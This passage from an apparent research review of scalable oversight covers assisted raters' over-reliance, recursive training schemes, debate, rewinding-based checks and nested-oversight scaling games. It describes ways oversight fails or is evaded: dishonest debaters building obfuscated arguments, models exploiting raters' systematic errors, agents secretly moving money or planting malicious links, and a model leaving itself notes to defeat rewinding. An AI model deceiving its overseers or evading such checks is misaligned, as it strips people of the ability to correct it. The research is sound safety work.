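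The explanations helped most when they saved people work, for instance by pointing to the relevant part of a long story. They did harm on tedious tasks that a careful person could have finished alone, such as evaluating a long logical expression, where people used the suggestion as a shortcut. Raters also tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was correct.

The instructions allowed people in every condition to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely only on AI. Some people may therefore have used a chatbot for their "unaided" ratings, which would make the suggestions look less influential than they were.

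### Subtask delegation

A different approach is to ask people only about the parts of a problem that the model is unsure of. In Xu and colleagues' version of subtask delegation, GPT-5 mini split each item into about nine subtasks, answered each one and rated its confidence in the answer. Raters had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could correct its answers to the others. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

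These are the numbers of correct answers on the 122 uncertain items, again using a vote of three:

| Type of item | Items | Unaided people | People with delegation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up and combine | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
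| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Delegation worked best on questions that required separate look-ups, such as finding a politician who took office in the year of two other events. The model often had low confidence in one of the facts, which a rater could find online without understanding the rest of the question. On the stories, the model answered nearly every subtask itself and people only matched its score, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. There were so few items of each type that most of the differences could be due to chance.

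The failure on deception is much clearer. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model split the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments. None of the subtasks was to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so raters never got to judge this. On the items that didn't involve deception, people got 34 of 105 right unaided and 36 with delegation.

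Decomposition failed on the science questions for two other reasons. Some questions required people to weigh several pieces of specialist evidence together, which no single subtask covered. On others, the model answered every subtask with high confidence but still reached a wrong conclusion, and no later step could catch the mistake.

Shi and colleagues used a revised version in which the model stated the overall objective and explained how each subtask served it. This seems to have prevented the complete failure. On SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an agent may be sabotaging its task, groups of three were right 71.7% of the time with delegation and about 61% without it. But Gemini, the model that wrote the subtasks, also scored 71.7%, so the raters may simply have been accepting its answers.

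### Fewer corrections where the model was wrong

The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues is the largest test so far of whether people who get help still make the corrections they would have made without it. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether a model's message is deceptive. Without help, groups of three could have corrected Claude Sonnet on 12.7% of the items.

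Some raters then received up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. To discourage copying, the interface showed the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence. Others worked with the revised subtask delegation, run by Gemini. The figures in the last column follow from the published ones:

| Help | Accuracy on all items | Where the assisting model was wrong | Where it was right |
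|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 76% → 84% |
| Subtask delegation with Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 78% → 89% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, but unaided groups caught about 500 of Sonnet's mistakes and groups that saw its candidate answers caught about 280.

Raters still relied too much on the model when its ranking was hidden. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on screen, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on questions asking which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The explanations were evidently persuasive enough to mislead raters without the ranking.

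In one case, a trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and mentioned the tip in its report to its manager. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tip's role. All three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet presented both answers but argued more fully that the agent was hiding its reasons, and all three assisted raters called the report deceptive. They were less confident than the unaided raters, which suggests that they had doubts but deferred to the model.

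On detailed plans that were unsafe for the robot to carry out, the share of correct refusals fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with delegation, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Help that makes raters more permissive might be acceptable in a shopping assistant, but it is a poor tradeoff in safety work.

Shi and colleagues state that these comparisons are observational and do not establish that the help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies on a recruitment site over about a month in the summer of 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small. Eleven people gave all the unaided ratings of the robot tasks, compared with 43 for delegation, so a few unusually careful people could account for much of that difference.

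Wrong reference answers may also exaggerate the fall. If the model is right and the reference answer is wrong, a rater persuaded by the model counts as over-reliant. If a tenth of the reference answers were wrong and Sonnet was right on all of those items, they would make up 29% of its apparent mistakes. Shi and colleagues found such a case in SHADE-Arena. Raters seemed to have relied too much on a model that called a transcript suspicious, but the transcript did contain the data theft the model described.

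Even so, some form of help probably does lead people to correct fewer of the model's mistakes. People's accuracy on cases the model got wrong fell by about 15 points with two different models and two forms of help. Jain and colleagues, who ran their groups at the same time, found a drop of similar size when they showed fact-checkers the model's reasoning and verdicts.

Shi and colleagues tested a routing rule that used a rater's answer only when the rater's adjusted confidence was higher than Sonnet's, but it did not undo the harm from over-reliance. The rule already chose Sonnet's answer on 60 to 70% of items, so it captured most of the benefit of assistance where Sonnet was right. Where Sonnet was wrong, the combined answers were still 7.2 points less accurate when raters had seen its candidates. With delegation, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Raters using delegation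 also reported higher confidence, so the rule chose their answers more often.

### Scoring raters on the model's mistakes

The most useful safeguard is to measure the accuracy of assisted raters and an unaided group separately on items the model gets wrong. The evidence for this is good, since it revealed problems in all of these studies that overall accuracy would have hidden. However, it detects over-reliance without reducing it.

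The items should come from the model's past answers to questions with reference answers, and an expert should recheck the reference wherever the model disagrees with it. Each group needs to judge roughly 140 of the model's mistakes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 21%, the drop Shi and colleagues observed. If the model is right 90% of the time, that means about 1,400 items in all, mixed so that raters cannot guess which ones are the test.

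Scoring an individual rater reliably takes many model mistakes. After 20, the rater's score still has a margin of about 22 points either way. It is therefore better to pool results across raters when judging the assistant's help, and to wait for more data before judging any one rater.

Researchers should record the advice each rater saw, because a model may answer differently in conversation than it did when they first tested it. In their earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had given the wrong one when asked directly. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the conversation, so people had not caught a mistake. In 40 others, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions may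 stop working on models that answer consistently.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking raters for a judgement before showing them any advice gives a direct measure of over-reliance. Among items where the rater was right at first and the advice was wrong, the over-reliance rate is the share on which the rater switched to a wrong answer. If there are 50 such items and raters switch on 20 of them, the rate is 40%. Counting the wrong first judgements that good advice corrected shows how many correct answers would be lost by removing the advice.

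This step may also reduce over-reliance, but that is less certain. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring people to decide first can reduce it. Shi and colleagues call the step a promising candidate for safety work but did not test it. In the experiment with GPT-4, every participant gave a probability before seeing the answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose during the research. No group skipped the first judgement, so the experiment can't show whether that judgement made the rise smaller.

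The first judgement may have come too early to be of much use, because someone who has only guessed has no view to defend. In the earlier experiment, which used similar questions, people's first answers were right 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It might be better for people to do the research first, commit to an answer and only then look at the model's.

The ten people who researched the questions without AI reached 73%, so raters who judge before reading the advice would often have a sound view of their own. This order adds little time, because raters would do the research anyway and reading the advice takes only a minute or two. None of these studies tested it. A trial of it would still need a fully unaided group, because raters who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first judgement.

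### Leaving out the verdict

Support for withholding the model's verdict from raters comes from fact-checking. Jain and colleagues found that showing only search results and quotations helped raters who were new to the task and did not make them worse where the model was wrong. None of the studies described here tested this approach on detecting deception or judging an agent's actions, where the relevant evidence may be harder to isolate.

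Even when the final verdict is removed, other parts of the help can reveal it. In one case, a delegation interface included "which of two replies is better overall" as a subtask and filled in the model's answer. All three assisted raters chose the reply the model had picked, while all three unaided raters had chosen the other, which was the reference answer. Anyone building such an interface should check whether a person could work out the model's conclusion from what remains on screen.

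Withholding a correct verdict can also lead raters to make mistakes. Shi and colleagues describe a question that asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini answered correctly, but the three raters saw only its subtasks, some with answers filled in. Each rater started from a different filled-in name and arrived at a different wrong director. Quotations would at least have let them check those names.

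The output to be judged is often itself the model's verdict. A rater checking whether a chatbot's answer is correct has to read it at some point, and may guess what the model would conclude even before seeing it. Recchia and colleagues expect this to bias judgements in many real settings. The rater can answer a short factual question before seeing the chatbot's reply, but there may be no practical way to do this for a long report. In that case, the best option is probably to have the assistant gather evidence about individual claims without rating them.

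Showing people an argument for each answer is another way to avoid steering them towards one. In the GPT-3.5 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who first read such arguments moved less towards the model's answer. From an average starting confidence of 53%, their confidence in that answer would have risen to about 77%, compared with 85% for participants who had not read the arguments. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong.

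However, the researchers had not planned that last comparison, and each person answered only one such question. The probabilities people gave were also less accurate on average. Since neither these participants nor the fact-checkers became clearly more accurate overall, the method is worth piloting only where catching the model's mistakes matters most.

### Rechecking as raters and models change

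A form of help that passes these tests can fail them later. Jain and colleagues found that as the fact-checkers practised, evidence alone stopped helping and the more leading forms of help became harmful. This is good evidence for retesting once raters have gained experience, but it comes from one task, and none of these studies tested how often to retest.

A new model is another reason to repeat the test. It will make different mistakes, so the old model's errors no longer show which mistakes raters will miss. Raters may also trust the new model more because it is right more often, even though its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. The repeat needs new items, since returning raters may remember the old ones, and more of them, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 2,800 questions to produce 140 mistakes, compared with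 about 1,400 for one that is right 90% of the time.

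## Using assisted raters to train better assistants

In a recursive scheme, people train an assistant on tasks they can check, use it to judge harder tasks, and train the next assistant on those judgements. Because the assistant changes every round, the labelling team has to repeat its tests every round. If each round extends what people can judge, a developer could in principle supervise systems far beyond any rater's unaided ability, but a mistake that nobody catches in one round becomes training data for the next.

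### One chain, from short functions to whole codebases

Code review makes a convenient example, because the first round can start from known answers:

1. Contractors insert bugs into short functions, and raters judge comments on the altered code. The developer trains the first critic on these judgements.
2. Raters judge programs of several thousand lines, with the first critic's comments beside the code. The developer trains a second critic on their judgements of which comments were right.
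3. Raters use the second critic to judge changes that affect a whole codebase, and these judgements train a third.

Only the first round has an answer key. From the second round on, the training signal is whatever a person and the previous critic agree on.

For example, timing faults appear only when two parts of a program run at once. Short functions rarely contain them, so the first critic never learns to look for them. In the second round, a candidate critic might flag a real timing fault in a long program. The rater can't confirm the fault and the first critic doesn't flag it, so the rater marks it as a false alarm. Training then teaches the second critic to stop reporting such faults, which worsens a blind spot it had started to overcome.

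Something like this happened within a single round of CriticGPT's training, when the critic stopped reporting kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Over-reliance adds to the problem. If raters catch fewer of the model's mistakes with help than without it, as in the largest study by Shi and colleagues, the mistakes they accept carry over into the next round of training.

### Iterated amplification

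Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei turned recursion into a training algorithm in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They call it iterated amplification. A person who can put questions to a model should answer better than the model alone, and the model then learns to give that better answer directly:

1. A person receives a question, splits it into subquestions, gets the current model's answer to each and combines the answers. The developer records each decision.
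2. A second model learns to imitate the person's decisions, both which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers.
3. This imitator takes the person's place on many more questions, which produces a large set of questions and answers.
4. The original model trains on this set until it can give the combined answer in one go. The cycle then repeats with harder questions.

One of their test problems involves a rule that shuffles 64 numbered items. The task is to find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule, say 40. Someone who can't work this out directly can ask where the item is after 20 applications, then ask where an item starting from that position goes after another 20. A model that can handle one application can therefore help produce answers for two, then four, and reaches 64 after six doublings, without anyone supplying the right answer for 64.

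The 2018 experiments trained small models on five such algorithmic problems, with a simple program in place of the person. These models learned at most modestly more slowly than models trained on correct answers. This is good evidence that the training loop can work when a perfect way of splitting the problem exists, but it provides no evidence about how well people can split messy questions.

In step 1, the person must find subquestions that the current model can answer, then combine the answers correctly. In step 2, the imitator has to make good decisions on questions the person never saw. Step 3 needs questions at every level of difficulty, because the model can't help the person with a question until it can answer the subquestions. In step 4, the model has to learn the combined answers almost perfectly.

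The last requirement is strict because errors build up as they do in a tree of summaries. Suppose the model is wrong 0.1% of the time on a single shuffle, and learning each doubling adds independent errors at the same rate. An answer for 64 shuffles then has 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127 chances for an error, so it is right only 88% of the time.

Some of these errors would disappear if the developer kept training on the easier questions, but a systematic error in how people split or combine questions would remain, because the imitator in step 2 learns it too.

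### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed the other main algorithm in the same 2018 paper that made the case for reward models. In recursive reward modelling, assistants help people *evaluate* an output, and the evaluations train a reward model in the usual way:

1. Users train a first set of agents on tasks they can judge without help.
2. For a task they can't judge, users list the kinds of help that would make it possible. Each kind of help is a task in its own right, and earlier agents perform it.
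3. Users evaluate outputs with this help, and the developer trains a reward model on their evaluations.
4. The developer trains a new agent against the reward model. This agent can then help with evaluations at the next level.

One proposed example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take users far too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Each task covers one aspect of the book and requires much less writing than a novel, so it should be easier to learn and to judge.

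The method assumes that evaluation is easier than production at every level, including the helpers' own tasks. Every chain of helpers must end in a task that an unaided person can judge. Together, the helpers must also cover everything that matters about the output. For example, a novel could pass all four checks above and still have a dull premise. The reward model must then predict the assisted evaluations accurately enough to remain reliable when an assistant is trained against it.

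Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, but its last step is different. In amplification, the new model imitates answers that a person and the old model produced together. In recursive reward modelling, it searches for whatever assisted raters will score highly, which can lead to better solutions than any rater would have thought of, but also to flaws that neither the raters nor their helpers notice. Labs have so far trained most of their critics and reviewers in a way closer to recursive reward modelling, so unnoticed flaws are the more relevant risk in practice.

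### Is a critique of a critique easier to judge?

Recursion would be easier to justify if judging became simpler at each level. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does when people judge people, when people judge models, and when models judge models.

In the first setting, 32 graduates, most of them working as data annotators, answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some answered from scratch. Others wrote critiques by reading two people's answers and reasoning, then choosing an answer themselves. At the next level, participants read two answers and two critiques of them before choosing. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

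Individual accuracy rose at every level on all five tests, while the time per question mostly fell. But someone at the third level has the work of four other people to read, so one answer is the wrong thing to compare it with. By the researchers' count, a critique of critiques takes about five times the effort of one answer in total. They therefore also compared it with majority votes that cost about the same:

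| Test (64 questions each) | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual patterns | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Most of the gain disappears when the comparison is with the better vote instead of a single answer. On mathematics, it falls from 24 points to 4. The average lead over the better vote is 1.4 points, or about four questions out of 320. A further level, tried on two of the tests, beat the best vote using similar compute by 3.9 points on English and 2.6 on mathematics, a difference of two or three questions on each test.

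The critiques of critiques never did worse than the better vote, so there may be a small real advantage. Wen and colleagues also checked whether participants were just following the majority of the judgements they saw. Doing so would have given 81.3% on mathematics, well below the 90.6% they achieved, so they were adding something of their own. Participants also reported higher confidence at higher levels, though the studies of over-reliance give reason to discount that.

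The second setting is closer to scalable oversight. The same participants judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on harder mathematics and English questions. The models wrote the answers and all the critiques except the last, which a person supplied:

| Test and model | Model's own answers | Person alone | Person judging two answers | Person judging two critiques | One level higher |
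|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who compared two of the model's answers were more accurate than the model in all four rows, by 2 to 7 points, even though they scored far lower alone. Adding critiques raised their accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and adding a further level lowered it by 0.4. With 64 questions per test, either change could be due to chance.

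This setting did not compare methods at equal effort, so a vote among several people who had each compared two answers might have matched the deeper critiques, as it nearly did in the first setting. The researchers had also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This excluded the confident, consistent errors that people most need help with, since two samples of the model's answer would never disagree on them.

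In the third setting, models did all the judging, and higher levels mostly failed to improve on the original answers. One follow-up test helps explain why. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters received two answers, wrote a critique and gave its own final answer:

- When both answers were right, it was right 98.4% of the time.
- When one was right and one was wrong, it was right 55.5% of the time, little better than picking one at random.
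- When both were wrong, it was right 1.1% of the time.

The next two levels were no better. When both inputs were wrong, the model was nearly always wrong too, so a mistake common enough to appear in both usually passed through the whole chain. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 recovered from two wrong answers 13.6% of the time at the first level and 2.7% at the third.

These are small models from 2024, and current ones are much better critics. The results from the human experiments will probably hold up better, and they suggest spending money on one level of critique before trying two. A team that wants more levels of critique should first compare them with a vote that costs the same.

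### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a very capable critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). After running debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to pinpoint.

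For example, suppose two models debate whether a number with thousands of digits is prime. A quick calculation shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal any of its factors. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime by splitting the possible factors into a million ranges and claiming, in a separate step for each range, that it contains no factor.

At least one step is false, but finding it requires factoring the number, which we assume neither debater can do. The honest debater has to challenge a specific step. If just one is false, a random challenge fails 999,999 times in a million, and the judge sees the dishonest debater win.

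In this example the judge could run the quick calculation, so a debate would be unnecessary. The difficulty arises when the honest debater can't pass on their reason for doubt, for instance because it comes from long experience with similar problems. The judge can't simply accept "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest debater could say the same of any long and correct argument.

Recursive schemes are particularly vulnerable to arguments with hard-to-find flaws because they depend on long chains of reasoning that nobody reads in full. A dishonest debater can make such an argument without knowing where the flaw is, and a model trained to produce convincing arguments could make one without intending to deceive.

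### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their protocol gives the two models different jobs:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
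4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the false step. In the prime-number debate, it can give every range a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor. To gain anything, the prover has to pick out a range where this figure is clearly wrong, and it knows no more about the factors than the estimator does. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the argument as a whole has a probability of

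0.999999¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

which is too low to accept.

But the same tactic also works against an honest prover. If the number is prime, a dishonest estimator can still give 99.9999% for each range. The prover knows the true figure is 100%, but no judge could detect a difference of one in a million on a single range. The argument remains at 37% even though every step is correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring arguments to be stable: small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs a million steps all to be true isn't stable, but one that draws on several independent experiments may well be, because its conclusion survives if confidence in any of them drops slightly. For stable arguments, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, whereas under the older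 rules it might have needed vastly more.

The proof also requires a prover that can work out the right answers to its own subclaims and a person who judges the smallest ones correctly. It covers the best strategies in the game, but doesn't establish whether training would produce models that play them. Some true claims may also have no stable argument. The protocol leaves those claims unsettled, which is safer than accepting obfuscated arguments for false ones.

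### Rewinding the model

Debate assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) drops that assumption. Its method relies on the developer being able to save a model's state and restore it later, so that the model has no memory of anything asked in between.

The developer first has to describe the task as a fixed computation that consults an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody needs to know. Human judgement can serve as the oracle. One of their examples is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. Checking the report works roughly like this:

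1. The model completes the computation and prepares a full record of it, including the answer it expects from the oracle at each point. It keeps this record to itself.
2. The overseer saves the model's state and asks for one randomly chosen entry in the record.
3. The overseer restores the saved state before asking for each further entry.
4. The overseer checks that the entries are consistent, and puts a few of the questions to the real oracle to see whether the recorded answers match.

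If the overseer asked for the entries one after another, a dishonest model could adapt each answer to the earlier questions. Restoring the model's state before each question prevents this, so the model can do no better than if it had fixed the whole record in advance. An error-correcting code also spreads out the record's contents, so that a few look-ups are enough to expose an invalid record.

A few questions to the oracle are enough only if the computation is *robust*: the result must stay the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. A model that reports a wrong result must then have given false answers to more than that share of the questions, and k random checks miss them all with probability below

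(1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε at 5%, 90 checks bring this below 1%, however long the computation is.

Guan and colleagues prove that an honest model always passes, while a dishonest one gets a wrong answer accepted at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has. Five independent runs would reduce that limit to (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%. After a one-time preparation step, the overseer's work depends mainly on ε and the length of the input and output, and very little on the size of the computation.

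They also built the system and tried it with a small image classifier as the oracle. The largest computation would have needed about 67 million oracle queries if run directly, but the overseer needed a median of about 76 and took an eighth of the time. Checking was faster than running the computation only when the computation needed more than about seven million queries. These runs allowed a chance of error of less than one in a trillion, compared with one in three in the theorem.

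The memory condition is hard for current AI agents to meet. The proof fails if the model can store anything outside the part the overseer rewinds. An agent that can write to a shared file, send a message or post to a website could leave itself a note about the earlier questions. The method therefore needs the model to be strictly isolated.

The robustness requirement also excludes many ordinary questions. If 70% of 10,000 customer complaints concern late delivery, then the question of whether most of them do is robust. But a search for one illegal clause in a thousand pages of contracts isn't robust, because a single page can determine the answer. Debate is better suited to that question. Prover-estimator debate has a limit similar to rewinding's, because an argument with one indispensable weak step is not stable. So neither proof covers arguments that a single gap would invalidate.

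Someone also has to write down the computation in advance, including which questions go to people and how their answers combine, so the decomposition problem has to be solved first. Both proofs also assume that people's answers are correct. If raters share a misconception, the model's record will match their mistaken answers and the overseer will find no discrepancy.

### Supervising stronger models in stages

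Proofs about one round don't show how many rounds a developer can chain together. To study this, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play games in which one side acted as overseer and the other tried to get past it. In one game, a model hid a backdoor in code and the overseer had to find it. Another was a debate, and a third was the party game Mafia, in which some players conceal their role.

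They measured strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A player with a lead of d points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. For each game, they estimated how a model's skill at overseeing or evading depends on its general ability. Skill rose with ability over a middle range, but was flat both for models too weak to play properly and for those already near the limit of what the game rewards.

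They then used these measurements to calculate the prospects of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next stage. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the calculated chances of success were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

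With larger gaps, the chances fall further.

More stages do not always help. Suppose an overseer succeeds 95% of the time against a model of equal ability (odds of 19 to 1), and the odds fall tenfold for every 400 points by which the model is stronger. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one stage then succeeds 66% of the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed 86% of the time, so both succeed 73% of the time. With four stages of 100 points, the total drops to 70% because each added stage can also fail.

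If the overseer succeeds only half the time against an equally capable model, splitting the capability gap into two stages lowers the overall success rate from 9% to 6%. Before planning a chain, a developer therefore most needs to know how reliable oversight is when the two models are about equally capable. If it isn't already very reliable, adding stages won't make up for it.

The percentages in the table come from 2025 experiments with models in four games, so they aren't forecasts. In those experiments, one loss counts as complete failure and no person takes part. A real developer could do better by running several checks, investigating a suspicious result and delaying the next stage. But the calculation treats failures at different stages as independent, and a real chain could do worse if each new overseer inherits the blind spots of the last.

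### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether such schemes can work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and the forum user gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky has long argued that superhuman AI will probably be catastrophic. Irving co-invented debate and is now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. Yudkowsky began by predicting that they would disagree about how hard alignment is. He thinks that aligning superhuman systems is beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. They later discussed scalable oversight at length.

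Yudkowsky's strongest argument against training on human judgements, from his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is that raters make systematic and predictable errors, so a model that learns perfectly from their feedback also learns those errors. He argues that a sufficiently capable model will find outputs that exploit them. In his view, adding a second model as critic or opponent does not solve this, because sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate against the person their rivalry is meant to help.

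The strongest reply comes from Irving's published work. A good protocol needs a person who is usually right about small, well-chosen questions, and rules under which honesty is the winning strategy. That person doesn't have to be able to judge the whole answer, or even be hard to fool in general. Researchers can examine the rules mathematically before anyone relies on them. With obfuscated arguments, for example, researchers identified the weakness, described it precisely and then designed a protocol that removes it for stable arguments. Debate also rewards one model only when the other loses, which discourages them from cooperating during training.

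Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on systematic errors so far. The proofs take human judgement as given, and the trials with raters show that people make some of the same mistakes and that a model's help can make these shared mistakes more common. Irving's approach would have to limit people to questions on which such errors are rare, or detect when a debate has led them to other questions. This is an open research problem, but not an obviously hopeless one. The argument about coordination is harder to assess because it concerns systems much more capable than any in these experiments, so neither the proofs nor the games between models can settle it.

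Christiano's current position lies somewhere between the two. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November, Patel (2026) summarises his view as being that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, he told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow down "now", and added that a careful analysis would put the right moment in the past.

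## Training on the improved feedback and checking the result

Almost every experiment with people described so far ended when the raters gave their verdicts. More accurate ratings are useful only if training on them produces a better model, and there is much less evidence about that than about the accuracy of the ratings.

### The missing comparison

In a direct test, two groups of raters would judge the same outputs, one with a model's help and one without. The developer would train a reward model on each set of ratings, use each reward model to train a copy of the same starting model, and compare the two trained copies. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal way to evaluate critiques, but they did not do it for CriticGPT because of the cost. They assumed instead that ratings from people who catch more bugs would train a better model.

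They also say this assumption might be wrong because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and training may suffer if the new biases are consistent.

An invented example shows how this could happen even when help makes ratings more accurate on average. Suppose a starting model is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer to each prompt. On a fifth of the prompts, the wrong answer contains a timing fault, which the assistant never reports. If raters prefer the right answer with probability p, training changes the odds of that answer to (p / (1 − p))^β, as in the earlier calculation for sycophancy.

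| | Unaided raters | Assisted raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings right on ordinary flaws (80% of prompts) | 70% | 90% |
| Ratings right on timing faults (20% of prompts) | 70% | 40% |
| Ratings right overall | 70% | 80% |
| Model right after light training (β = 1) | 70% | 80% |
| Model right after heavy training (β = 5) | 99% | 82% |

The unaided raters make more mistakes, but they tend to favour the right answer on every kind of prompt, and heavy training amplifies that tendency. The assisted raters tend to favour the wrong answer on timing faults, and training amplifies that too. A test that stopped after light training would make the assisted ratings look better.

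The example makes unaided raters look better than they are, because real raters share errors even without help. In the largest study by Shi and colleagues, unaided groups were already wrong on nearly two-thirds of the items the model got wrong, so help strengthened an existing tendency toward wrong answers more than it created one. Before training on assisted ratings, a team should therefore find the kinds of item that raters get wrong more often than right, and check whether help increases or reduces their number.

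### Better labels and better reward models

Several later studies come close to the missing comparison, though none of those described here trains two models that differ only in whether the raters had help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, made the comparison as far as the reward model. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of answer pairs, with more help each time, and the researchers added each set to the training data of an existing reward model:

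| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Model-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The researchers had checked beforehand that the three sets produced reward models within 0.6 points of each other. The notes' 0.7-point advantage is therefore doubtful, but the tools made a larger difference than variation between the sets could explain. Practice may account for some of the tools' effect if the annotators used the full protocol last.

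The protocol also required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a model run the code when judging programs, and it did not let them leave the verdict to a language model. The experiment can't separate the effects of these rules, but they push annotators towards outside evidence, the kind of help that held up best in the fact-checking trial.

In the same project, filtering the data with language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the models similar examples that people had labelled raised the score by another 0.9 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the measured human advantage may be out of date.

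In mathematics, a program can supply labels in place of people. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a formal version, which the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects. The researchers used these labels to train a model to judge written proofs, and compared it with one trained in the same way on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels. The model trained on Lean's labels scored higher on four of five tests, including by 9.7 points on Hard2Verify. However, PRM800K covers short solutions to mathematics problems, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as in the source of their labels.

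A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a better final model. Liu and colleagues compared 31 public reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on other tests. They cite studies in which a reward model's RewardBench score had a weak or even inverse relationship with the quality of the models trained on its feedback.

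### Critiques that have to repair the output

A preference between two answers gives training very little information about what was wrong with the worse one. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, had people write critiques and tested each one by whether a model could use it to fix the output. The task was to describe short video clips in 200 to 400 words, covering details such as camera movement and which side of the frame a person is on. Their procedure has five steps:

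1. People label visual details that are easy to miss, such as camera shake or a change of focus.
2. A model drafts a caption from the video and these labels.
3. An annotator writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the caption using the critique.
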